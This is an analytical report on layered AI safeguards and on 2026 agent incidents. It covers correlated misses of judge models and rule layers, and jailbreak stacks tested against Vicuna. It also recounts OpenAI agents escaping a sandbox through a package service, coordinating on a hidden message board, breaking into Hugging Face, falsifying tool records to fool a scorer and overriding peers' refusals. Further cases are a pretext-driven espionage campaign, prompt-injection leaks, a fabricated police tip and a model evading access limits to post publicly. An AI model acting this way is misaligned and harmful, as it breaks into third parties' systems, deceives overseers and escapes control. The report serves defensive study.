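Even attackers who learn nothing from their failures can get through a stack by trying repeatedly. If the stack misses 1 percent of attacks and someone submits 100 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. If the stack misses 4.6 percent, the chance is about 99 percent. Attackers who learn from each failure need fewer attempts.

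Attackers may not need a single prompt that fools every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence. They also cite an older result that an attacker can defeat all the classifiers in a combined system with the effort needed to defeat one, by targeting a property they share.

### Rules and model judges on 1,119 agent actions

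Many agent products place a set of rules and one or more model judges between the agent and its tools. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this arrangement on 1,119 proposed agent actions. (This October study is separate from the one on permission checkers by Yang, Zhou and colleagues.)

The rule layer consisted of 174 text patterns. The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. Each layer received the proposed action and could allow it, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human. Yang assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, so the agent's own refusals could not improve the results. The answer key marked 560 of the actions to be blocked.

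| Pair | Separate miss rates | Predicted by multiplication | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | about 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Each of the two judges missed 59 actions, including 29 that both missed. A company that added the second judge to the first would therefore catch only about half of the actions the first had missed. The rules missed 7 of the 59 actions that one of these judges missed, about the same proportion as they missed overall. For the two judges, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.43.

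Yang converts joint miss rates into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product, and n is the number of independent layers with miss rate g that would produce the measured joint rate. For the two judges, ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. The rules and one judge were equivalent to about 2.1 independent layers, which means they missed the same actions slightly less often than two independent layers would.

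The minimum n is 1 only if the miss rates are equal. It rises as the rates differ more, so Yang reports it alongside each result. For the rules and a judge on unfamiliar actions, even complete overlap would have given an n between 1.54 and 1.73.

When referrals to a human counted as misses, any two judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together were worth only 1.65 layers and missed 19 of the 560 actions. Adding the rules reduced the misses to 2.

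Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang tested a DeepSeek model on two of the three sets of actions, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with each other. Better models may not solve this, because Goel and colleagues, cited by Ghanem, found that models' errors become more alike as capability rises.

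A layer's own accuracy also poorly predicted how much it added to the stack. An extra package of cloud security rules lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86 percent of the harmful actions by itself, yet it caught a few that three judges had missed.

The close match between 1.3 and 1.4 percent is weak evidence of independence, because the measured figure rests on seven actions. None of the four pairings of the rules with a judge met the standard Yang had set for declaring them independent. The data show no clear correlation between the rules and the judges, but they do not establish independence.

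The test also included no attacker who adapted to the layers. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge as protection. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53 percent of the harmful actions in a set covering cloud systems, identity and other areas the rules did not target. They missed about 6 percent in the other two sets, but the developers had tuned the rules on one and patched gaps that the other exposed. A rule layer that misses half of all cases will let through about half of what the judge misses, even if the two fail independently.

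The split between rules and judges was also weaker on 558 risky shell scripts from another research team. Every layer missed most of the scripts, and the overlap between rules and judges was about halfway between independence and complete overlap.

Yang could not determine why the judges fail together. Shared difficulty explained between 32 and 62 percent of the excess joint failures, depending on how the analysis measured difficulty and counted misses. Disguised commands got past two judges at once less often than other commands did, which suggests that disguise is not the cause, but there were too few such cases to be sure.

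### Seven safeguards around one model

The August 2026 study by Alotaibi and Ahmed tests chat models and does include an attacker who adapts. They protected Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is fairly easy to jailbreak, with seven safeguards: two filters for unusual text, two probes that read the model's activations, a guard model, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that scrambles copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers.

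The attack was an automated search that combined ready-made framing sentences with each of 100 harmful requests. It adjusted to whichever safeguard it faced. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that other work tends to merge:

- Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past two safeguards, using a new prompt for each?
- Do two safeguards miss the same prompt?
- How often does an attacker defeat the whole assembled stack?

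The two-layer formula applies only when both layers are tested with the same prompt. If two safeguards are tested separately, an attacker might get a request past each one with a different prompt that the other would have caught. The results would then make the pair look useless when it might work well.

Safeguards' failures may be correlated because the safeguards faced the same requests, rather than because they share weaknesses. When the attacker could write a new prompt for each safeguard, the 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. The researchers also attacked Vicuna three times with no safeguard. The average correlation between these runs, called the null correlation, was 0.620, and the three estimates behind it ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. No pair of safeguards exceeded the average by more than 0.026.

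The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment provides no evidence that any particular pairing was responsible. Most of the correlation came from differences in the difficulty of the requests, since Vicuna produces some harmful content much more readily than other content. Adjusting for this difficulty removed 71 percent of the average correlation. On Llama 2, which refuses far more often, the adjustment removed only 34 percent, but too few attacks succeeded on that model to estimate the null correlation reliably.

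In the next test, all seven safeguards received the same 800 attack prompts. Two blocked none of them, so their correlation with each other, and with having no safeguard, was exactly 1. Two others blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. These four safeguards passed nearly every prompt straight to Vicuna and returned its answer. On these attacks, a product protected by those four would depend almost entirely on whether Vicuna refused.

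A safeguard can block most prompts and still rely on the model's own refusals. On Llama 2, one of the probes blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but nearly all the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway, so the pattern of successful attacks was nearly the same as with no safeguard (a correlation of 0.965).

When the six safeguards other than the guard model were combined, 57 percent of attacks succeeded. With each safeguard used separately, 65 to 75 percent succeeded, and multiplying the six rates would have predicted 14 percent for the combination. Much of this error comes from counting Vicuna's own resistance six times, because 26 percent of attacks fail against Vicuna alone and every separate rate reflects those failures. Six safeguards that did nothing would each have a rate of 74 percent, and multiplying those rates would predict that only 16 percent of attacks succeed.

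Alotaibi and Ahmed used a more careful estimate, counting only the requests that had got past each of the six safeguards separately. It predicted that 47 percent would get past all six together, which was still 10 points too low. The best single safeguard had let 65 percent through, and adding the other five lowered that by only about 7 points. None of the four pairs of safeguards they attacked as a unit did better than its stronger member alone.

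When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 percent of a set of harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused 83 percent. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers, and in combination they caused refusals that none had caused alone.

The guard model, which had seemed to be the one strong layer, was weaker against a different kind of attack. The automated search succeeded in 74 percent of attacks against Vicuna alone, but only 3 percent with the guard in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried an attack in which another language model reads Vicuna's reply and rewrites the request. This attack succeeded 19 percent of the time against the guard, with about a thirtieth as many attempts as the search.

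The guard flagged the framing sentences of the automated search as a jailbreak, but it often classified the rewritten requests as harmless. This second attack succeeded only 22 percent of the time with no safeguard, so the guard may have added very little protection against it. The comparison is rough because the attacker searched separately in each condition and the prompts differed. But the guard's miss rate clearly depends on the attack, and so does any joint miss rate calculated from it. The full seven-layer stack had let through about 2 percent of the automated attacks, and the guard provided almost all of that protection.

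The study covers single-message jailbreaks of two small, old models, so its percentages do not apply to current agents. It also cannot test Yang's more hopeful result for fixed rules, because its only filter that used no model blocked almost nothing on Vicuna. Yang's comparison uses correlations from an earlier version of the study, which differ from those in the current version. The current version gives every search its own random seed because the researchers found that shared seeds could make two safeguards look more alike than they were.

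Both studies advise designers to test the assembled stack, because testing each layer separately cannot show how much protection the combination gives. Yang also recommends choosing layers that work by different means. Alotaibi and Ahmed do not, because designers could not use their correlations to identify which safeguards are near-substitutes for each other. They ask anyone who publishes such correlations to report the attack and the null correlation too.

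### Training methods that share weaknesses

Developers also stack methods inside the model, by training it in several ways to behave safely. Dung and Mai examined whether such methods would fail under the same conditions. They considered seven methods:

- Human feedback training rewards answers that people rate highly.
- AI feedback training uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
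- Weak-to-strong training has a less capable supervisor train a more capable model.
- Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and changes internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the results.

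They judged each method against seven conditions that could defeat it. The table gives their verdicts, with "yes" meaning that the method is vulnerable.

| Method | Too costly to adopt | Very high or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Answers hard to judge | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
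| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Early deception means a model learns to pretend to share its developers' goals. Emergent misalignment is the laboratory finding that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Bad generalization means good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations.

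The three methods that fit most easily into current training practice have almost the same weaknesses. All three adjust a pretrained model using judgments of its answers. The only difference is that human feedback training is safe from collusion, because no second AI rates the answers. A model that deceives its human raters may well deceive an AI rater too, so a developer who uses both human and AI feedback to teach refusals should hesitate to count them as two layers.

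Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since according to the table only bad generalization threatens both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, but no one has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses, but companies may reject them because of their cost or lower performance.

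Dung and Mai base these judgments on theory and call them exploratory and uncertain. They do not estimate any correlations, and two methods that share a weakness will not necessarily fail on the same occasion. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai warn in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both.

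## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Someone can also switch off several layers of protection at once. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well some of its models could hack and ran the test without most of the protections that surround its products. Hundreds of AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on July 21 and wrote that the models had run with "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

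Two longer accounts followed on August 26. OpenAI described the security failures and its response in a technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Most transcripts were far too long to read, so they left much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents.

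### The test and its sandbox

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. A model that declines such tasks scores badly regardless of skill, so OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking.

The sandbox was meant to make this safe. Each run had its own isolated computer environment, and OpenAI controlled network access separately from that environment. ExploitGym agents had no direct internet connection, but they needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores and distributes software packages. OpenAI hosted its own copy, which could download packages from the internet for them.

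This package service was the weak point. It was connected to the internet, so an agent that could make it fetch something other than a package could reach the internet through it. Many runs also shared the service, at first with the same credential, and it did not separate its users' activity.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues report that neither was a "helpful-only" model like the one Anthropic used to test its classifiers. The phrase "reduced cyber refusals" therefore does not mean the models had no tendency to refuse. OpenAI has not published a measure of how far it lowered that tendency.

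### Warnings from May to early July

The trouble began on May 8, during training, when an agent could not reach the linked files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. It tried to get online through the package service and failed, but left a file there. On May 12, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They did not need to exploit a security flaw to do this, because the credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files.

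By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around that time, but the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the board or understand its significance.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

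The agents' activity crashed the service on July 4. Investigators found an unauthorized administrator account and took the service offline. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights, and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

These repairs fixed the known faults, but the package service still connected the sandbox to the internet. Agents were online again shortly after midnight UTC on July 8.

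### The intrusion and its discovery

Later that day, agents built a new message board by creating folders whose names were messages. Wijk and colleagues traced the main board to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and was looking for ideas. More than 50 agents were using the board within hours, and about 1,200 had used it by July 13.

The agents quickly worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

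About 700 agents took part in the incident. On July 9, agents took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base on the internet. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on July 11, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose its production credentials. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

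A large share of them stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. To reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, it used an open-weight model, because the safeguards on hosted models had blocked the work. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets. When it published the disclosure on July 16, it still did not know whose agents had carried out the attack. Hugging Face could not influence whether the attacking model would refuse, so it had to rely entirely on its own controls for protection.

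OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research network, and on July 19 they gained full administrator access to a cluster of machines there, which set off an alert. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, which is how the two companies realized they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, eight days after Hugging Face ended the attack.

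### The protections that were missing

OpenAI's products have several protections that the evaluation lacked. The table lists them with what OpenAI found when it tested them after the incident.

| Missing protection | What it does in OpenAI's products | Finding after the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | Block dangerous cybersecurity tasks | Would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym responses |
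| Production system prompt | Tells the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions | Together with the production harness, can reduce infrastructure compromise more than 100-fold |
| Production harness | Supplies the model's context and carries out its tool calls | Tested only together with the system prompt |
| Automatic review | Has a second model check tool calls that need elevated permissions | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
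| Reasoning monitors | Read the model's reasoning and actions, and alert staff | Would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach |

Most of these were missing because of one decision, to measure the models' full ability. That decision made the models more willing to hack and also removed controls that might have stopped them, so both factors in the formula from the first section rose together. The decision was a common cause of failure, like the vibration in Knight and Leveson's aircraft example. Even a carefully measured joint miss rate for OpenAI's products would not apply to this run.

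The measurement required OpenAI to remove some safeguards, because if a classifier blocks the task, the score reflects the classifier and not the model. OpenAI's classifiers would have flagged the assigned hacking as well as the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could hardly have left them on unchanged.

However, a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff does not change the score, so OpenAI could have kept it on. Its explanation for not doing so has little to do with measuring ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), monitors covered many of its major training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. Telling the agents to leave outside systems alone would probably not have distorted the measurement either, since their task was to attack one assigned program.

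The remaining safeguards were the sandbox and ordinary monitoring of the research network. On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its environment and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the package service. The virtual machine and the network controls were separate barriers within the sandbox, but both had an exception for that service, so a flaw in it let the agent past both.

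### What OpenAI measured afterwards

The figure that has drawn the most attention comes from a test OpenAI built after the incident to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. With the production harness and system prompt, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of the rate with the lighter, generic prompts OpenAI uses for research models.

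This does not show how much of the incident refusals would have prevented. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, and gives no result for a model with its normal cyber refusals in the original setup. It also describes the harness inconsistently, as ChatGPT's in one passage of its report and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says the rate "can" drop this far, but does not give the underlying rates or the number of runs.

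A system prompt also does not close any route, so a system that improves a hundredfold because of one still relies on the model. The effect may not carry over to the next model, since Gupta and colleagues found that safety reminders helped one model a great deal and another hardly at all.

A much lower rate of misbehavior might not have been enough in this case either. A hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that joined the attack would leave seven. This calculation is crude, because with fewer agents on the board, each would have had less help. But it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face credentials, and only one to develop the malicious dataset that hundreds of others copied or built on. When agents can share what they find, the chance that at least one misbehaves matters more than the average rate.

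OpenAI's result for automatic review has similar limits. OpenAI chose the recorded runs behind it and does not report how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged. ExploitGym's instructions did state which vulnerability the agent should use. In the study by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, a stated scope greatly helped Codex's checker, but the checker still missed at least a fifth of the out-of-scope actions.

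The evidence for the reasoning monitors is more encouraging, because the agents wrote down their intentions openly and a monitor would not have needed to infer much. For example, one agent noted in its reasoning that the group was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, and called this "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI says its monitoring system would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. But it tested the system it had in August, after using the incident to improve detection of this kind of behavior, so the result shows how well a monitor does on a case its developers had already studied. OpenAI also does not give the exact time of the page, so it is unclear whether staff would have received it before the agents took over the Modal customer's application on July 9.

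Somebody also has to act on an alert. OpenAI already had one on June 27, but responders let the evaluation continue after correctly identifying it.

Monitoring would be harder if agents tried to deceive it. At least 20 percent of the agents in the transcripts showed an interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, nearly always to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent managed to falsify some tool calls, all in small and obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. A monitor that reads only actions might miss such changes, but one that also reads the agents' reasoning would have had a good chance of catching them in this incident, because the agents made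 little effort to hide their plans when reasoning.

### The agents that declined

Some agents refused to join. One saw on the board that others were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" in its reasoning, and concluded "We won't." Another recognized malicious activity and stayed away. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

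Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it, some only briefly. Many had recognized that the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this in its reasoning, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* argues that a model often lacks the information to tell an authorized action from an unauthorized one. In this incident, many agents had that information and took unauthorized actions anyway. Clearer rules might have helped in some runs, but they would not have told these agents anything new.

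The agents were inconsistent about what they refused. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and another vetoed the email as social engineering. The agent that objected had itself found the stolen credentials and developed the malicious dataset. This may be because contacting a stranger under false pretenses resembles the harmful requests in safety training more closely than uploading a file does, but nobody has tested this.

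Messages from other agents could also override a refusal. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's system because the task did not authorize harm to real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. This closely resembles prompt injection, because the other agent had no authority over the task. OpenAI had trained the research model to cooperate with other agents, which may have made it worse at ignoring such instructions.

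Refusals did little to protect Hugging Face, because an agent that refused did not stop the others. None of them alerted a human, either. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead. No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, so the objections they wrote there reached nobody at OpenAI during the attack.

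### Why it happened

OpenAI's account emphasizes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. OpenAI also found that the research model cheated and probed the surrounding systems more as its training progressed, and that this behavior sometimes earned rewards.

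OpenAI first reported that the models were looking for test solutions. Wijk and colleagues later had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled about 60 percent as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 percent as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The researchers had little time to check these labels, and the two motives are hard to separate, but both involve cheating on the test.

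Removing impossible tasks would therefore help, but a company could not safely depend on it. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way, and nobody had identified all of these beforehand. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to ensure every task is solvable at the scale of its training runs, and the spreadsheet task in May was impossible by accident.

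The motive alone would have harmed nobody outside OpenAI if the sandbox had held. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox and that the agents used previously unknown flaws. The flaws were indeed unknown, but by July OpenAI had good reason to expect more of them. Agents had reached the internet through the package service in May and gained administrator rights over it in June, and OpenAI's repairs lasted only until July 8. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes for a later version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with eight separate flaws. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, add that the same research model had escaped its sandbox during other tests, though OpenAI did not say when. A team can avoid giving a capable hacking model access to a large, complicated program that has its own internet connection, even though it cannot know about a particular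 flaw in advance.

The evidence for hidden reliance on refusals varies by route. On the route to the internet, the failure was mainly in the sandbox. OpenAI had built controls to stop an agent that tried to get out, and those controls failed. OpenAI also knew it had lowered the models' cyber refusals, so it was not counting on refusals to block hacking in general.

OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from each other, but nothing outside the model stopped one from leaving a note in the package service for another to read. In May, doing so required only the permissions OpenAI had given them. Their isolation depended on no agent trying to communicate, which the description of the sandbox as isolated did not mention. This fits the definition of hidden reliance, although the behavior it relied on was closer to staying within a task than to refusing a harmful request. The consequences were large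 because the message board let hundreds of agents use credentials and techniques that a few had found.

Nobody yet knows whether the models' normal cyber refusals would have prevented the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the actions, but they did not investigate this. The hundredfold difference in OpenAI's later test suggests how such a weakness can stay hidden. If a product used the same package service with the production prompt and harness, its agents would try to break out much less often, and the service could look secure for a long time.

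### OpenAI's call for independent controls

OpenAI concludes that no single control should ever be assumed fully robust. It wants every security objective to have several overlapping, independent controls, covering prevention, detection and response, and it expects models to attack the controls themselves. It argues that with such a design, a group of agents "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls".

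The agents in July got past one barrier at a time and stored what they had learned where other agents could find it, so a later agent could start from an earlier one's success. On July 19, agents running on a different model used key material left over from the earlier attacks to regain administrator rights over the package service. Independent controls still help against such attackers, but mainly if the defenders notice and repair the first failure before the agents reach the next barrier.

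Several of OpenAI's changes address this. It now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under such a rule, anyone who wanted the run to continue on June 27 would have had to show that the alert was false. A decision to measure a model's full ability also no longer removes the monitoring.

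OpenAI has also removed the package service from the research environment where the agents ran. High-risk code must now run in a virtual machine with two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. OpenAI plans to test these limits continuously, but does not report how often the new layers fail together.

Under the new design, high-risk runs may not reach the internet directly or through other systems, but they can use a service that provides cached internet content when a particular job needs it. On May 26, agents with access to OpenAI's earlier service of this kind used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for further internet requests.

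## Other agent incidents, sorted by how the refusal layer failed

OpenAI had reduced refusals in the models that broke into Hugging Face. In most of the other agent incidents that became public in 2025 and 2026, the models seem to have had their ordinary safety training, but it did not prevent the harmful action. In some, an attacker lied to the model, and in others the request looked so ordinary that the model had no reason to refuse. In several, there was no attacker, and the model went too far in trying to finish its task.

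To show that a design relied on refusals, the evidence must establish that nothing outside the model would have stopped the harmful action. The action alone is always consistent with such reliance but doesn't prove it.

### An espionage campaign built on a false story

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

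The group had written software that gave Claude one technical job after another, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. The human operators chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from studying a system to breaking into it. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes on the results.

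Claude's training was an obstacle at first. The operators got past it by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were doing defensive testing. Their software also split each attack into tasks that looked legitimate individually, and Claude never received the wider plan. A network scan looks the same whoever orders it, so Claude had little besides the operators' story to judge its purpose by.

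Claude Code's approval prompts and sandbox didn't help, because they protect the person running the agent, who in this case was the attacker. The only controls left were Anthropic's monitoring of its own service and the defenses of the organizations under attack. Anthropic reports that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organizations.

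Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took. It also does not explain why most of the 30 targets escaped. Their security may have held, and Claude's mistakes probably helped them, since it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret.

The evidence shows that Anthropic relied on refusals until it detected the campaign, because none of its controls stopped the first break-ins once Claude had accepted the attackers' story. It is less clear that this reliance was hidden, since Anthropic had a second layer, which ended the campaign. The pattern of activity over time exposed the attackers, whereas a filter that judged one request at a time would have received the same innocent-looking tasks as Claude.

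### Requests with nothing to refuse

Security researchers published demonstrations of several attacks on AI agents in July 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four of them appeared within about ten days.

One of the four involved Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act on web pages. The extension has nine built-in tasks, which it runs when the user clicks. The company Manifold Security found that the extension never checked whether a click came from a person, so any other extension in the same browser could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

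Claude had no reason to refuse, because people install the extension to have it do such tasks, and it could not tell a forged click from a real one. The design relied on the click check, so this case is poor evidence of reliance on refusals. It belongs with the forged approvals in Google's Agent Development Kit, where software also accepted a confirmation without verifying who gave it. Constantin adds that Manifold rates the flaw as high severity by default and as critical when the user has turned on "Act without asking" mode, in which the reading happens silently. The difference suggests that an attentive user still has a chance to notice the reading in the default mode.

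A second July attack targeted Claude's ordinary chat product, which keeps memories of a user's past conversations and can open web pages. An attacker who plants instructions in a page could try to make Claude open a web address that contains private details. To prevent this, Anthropic restricted Claude's fetch tool to exact addresses that the user typed or that the companion search tool returned (Willison, 2026). The restriction does not depend on Claude's decisions, and Willison had been impressed by it.

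Ayush Paul, a researcher, found a hole in the fetch rule, the layer meant to stop leaks, and got Claude to leak what it remembered. This case is better evidence of reliance because, once the rule failed, only Claude's own suspicion could have protected the memories. Anyone who had credited the product with two layers against this attack would have been counting that suspicion as one of them.

In the third attack, later in the year, a researcher asked Claude Code to summarize a web page and ended up in control of the agent. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes the attack as a sequence of small decisions by the agent. It switched from one way of fetching the page to another, unpacked an archive, declined to use a ready-made program and wrote its own decoder instead. Nobody approved the sequence as a whole, though each decision in it was defensible.

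The model refused only one step, then found another way to reach the same goal. The agent was in auto mode, where a classifier normally checks shell commands, so the classifier presumably approved the commands one by one, and both layers missed the same thing. The incident fits reliance on refusals but does not show it, because the design included a check outside the agent.

### A false tip to the police

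On July 18, 2026, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness account of an unsolved killing. No attacker was involved. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages had a police tip form.

The only limits on what Claude could submit were apparently in its instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. In its tip to the police, Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

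This incident shows reliance on the model, because nothing outside the model checked the form before it went out. Instructions that banned forms would probably have prevented this tip, but a list of forbidden actions always has gaps, and the developer counts on the model's judgment to fill them. Safety training should lead a model to refuse to invent evidence in a homicide case, even without a specific rule against it.

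The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators. That spam filter belonged to the police and was not designed with AI agents in mind. A more convincing tip might have reached a detective. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the submission in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

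The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to bypass its fetch tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

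In the fetch tool cases, unlike in Paul's attack, Claude worked around the tool's limits without an attacker's help. Designers often test such limits against hostile web pages, but an agent may also look for gaps in them just to finish its task.

Anthropic had already strengthened its monitoring before it found the tip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on August 31, describes a new classifier that watches for models that probe or escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. By that description, it might well have missed the police form, since the test gave Claude internet access on purpose and submitting a form is not an escape. In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its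 monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

### An unwanted pull request

OpenAI described a milder case in July 2026. A model it had assigned to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, found an improvement. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI had told the model to announce results only in the company's Slack. The contest's public instructions ask for a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions instead, spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on outside access, and posted its work publicly.

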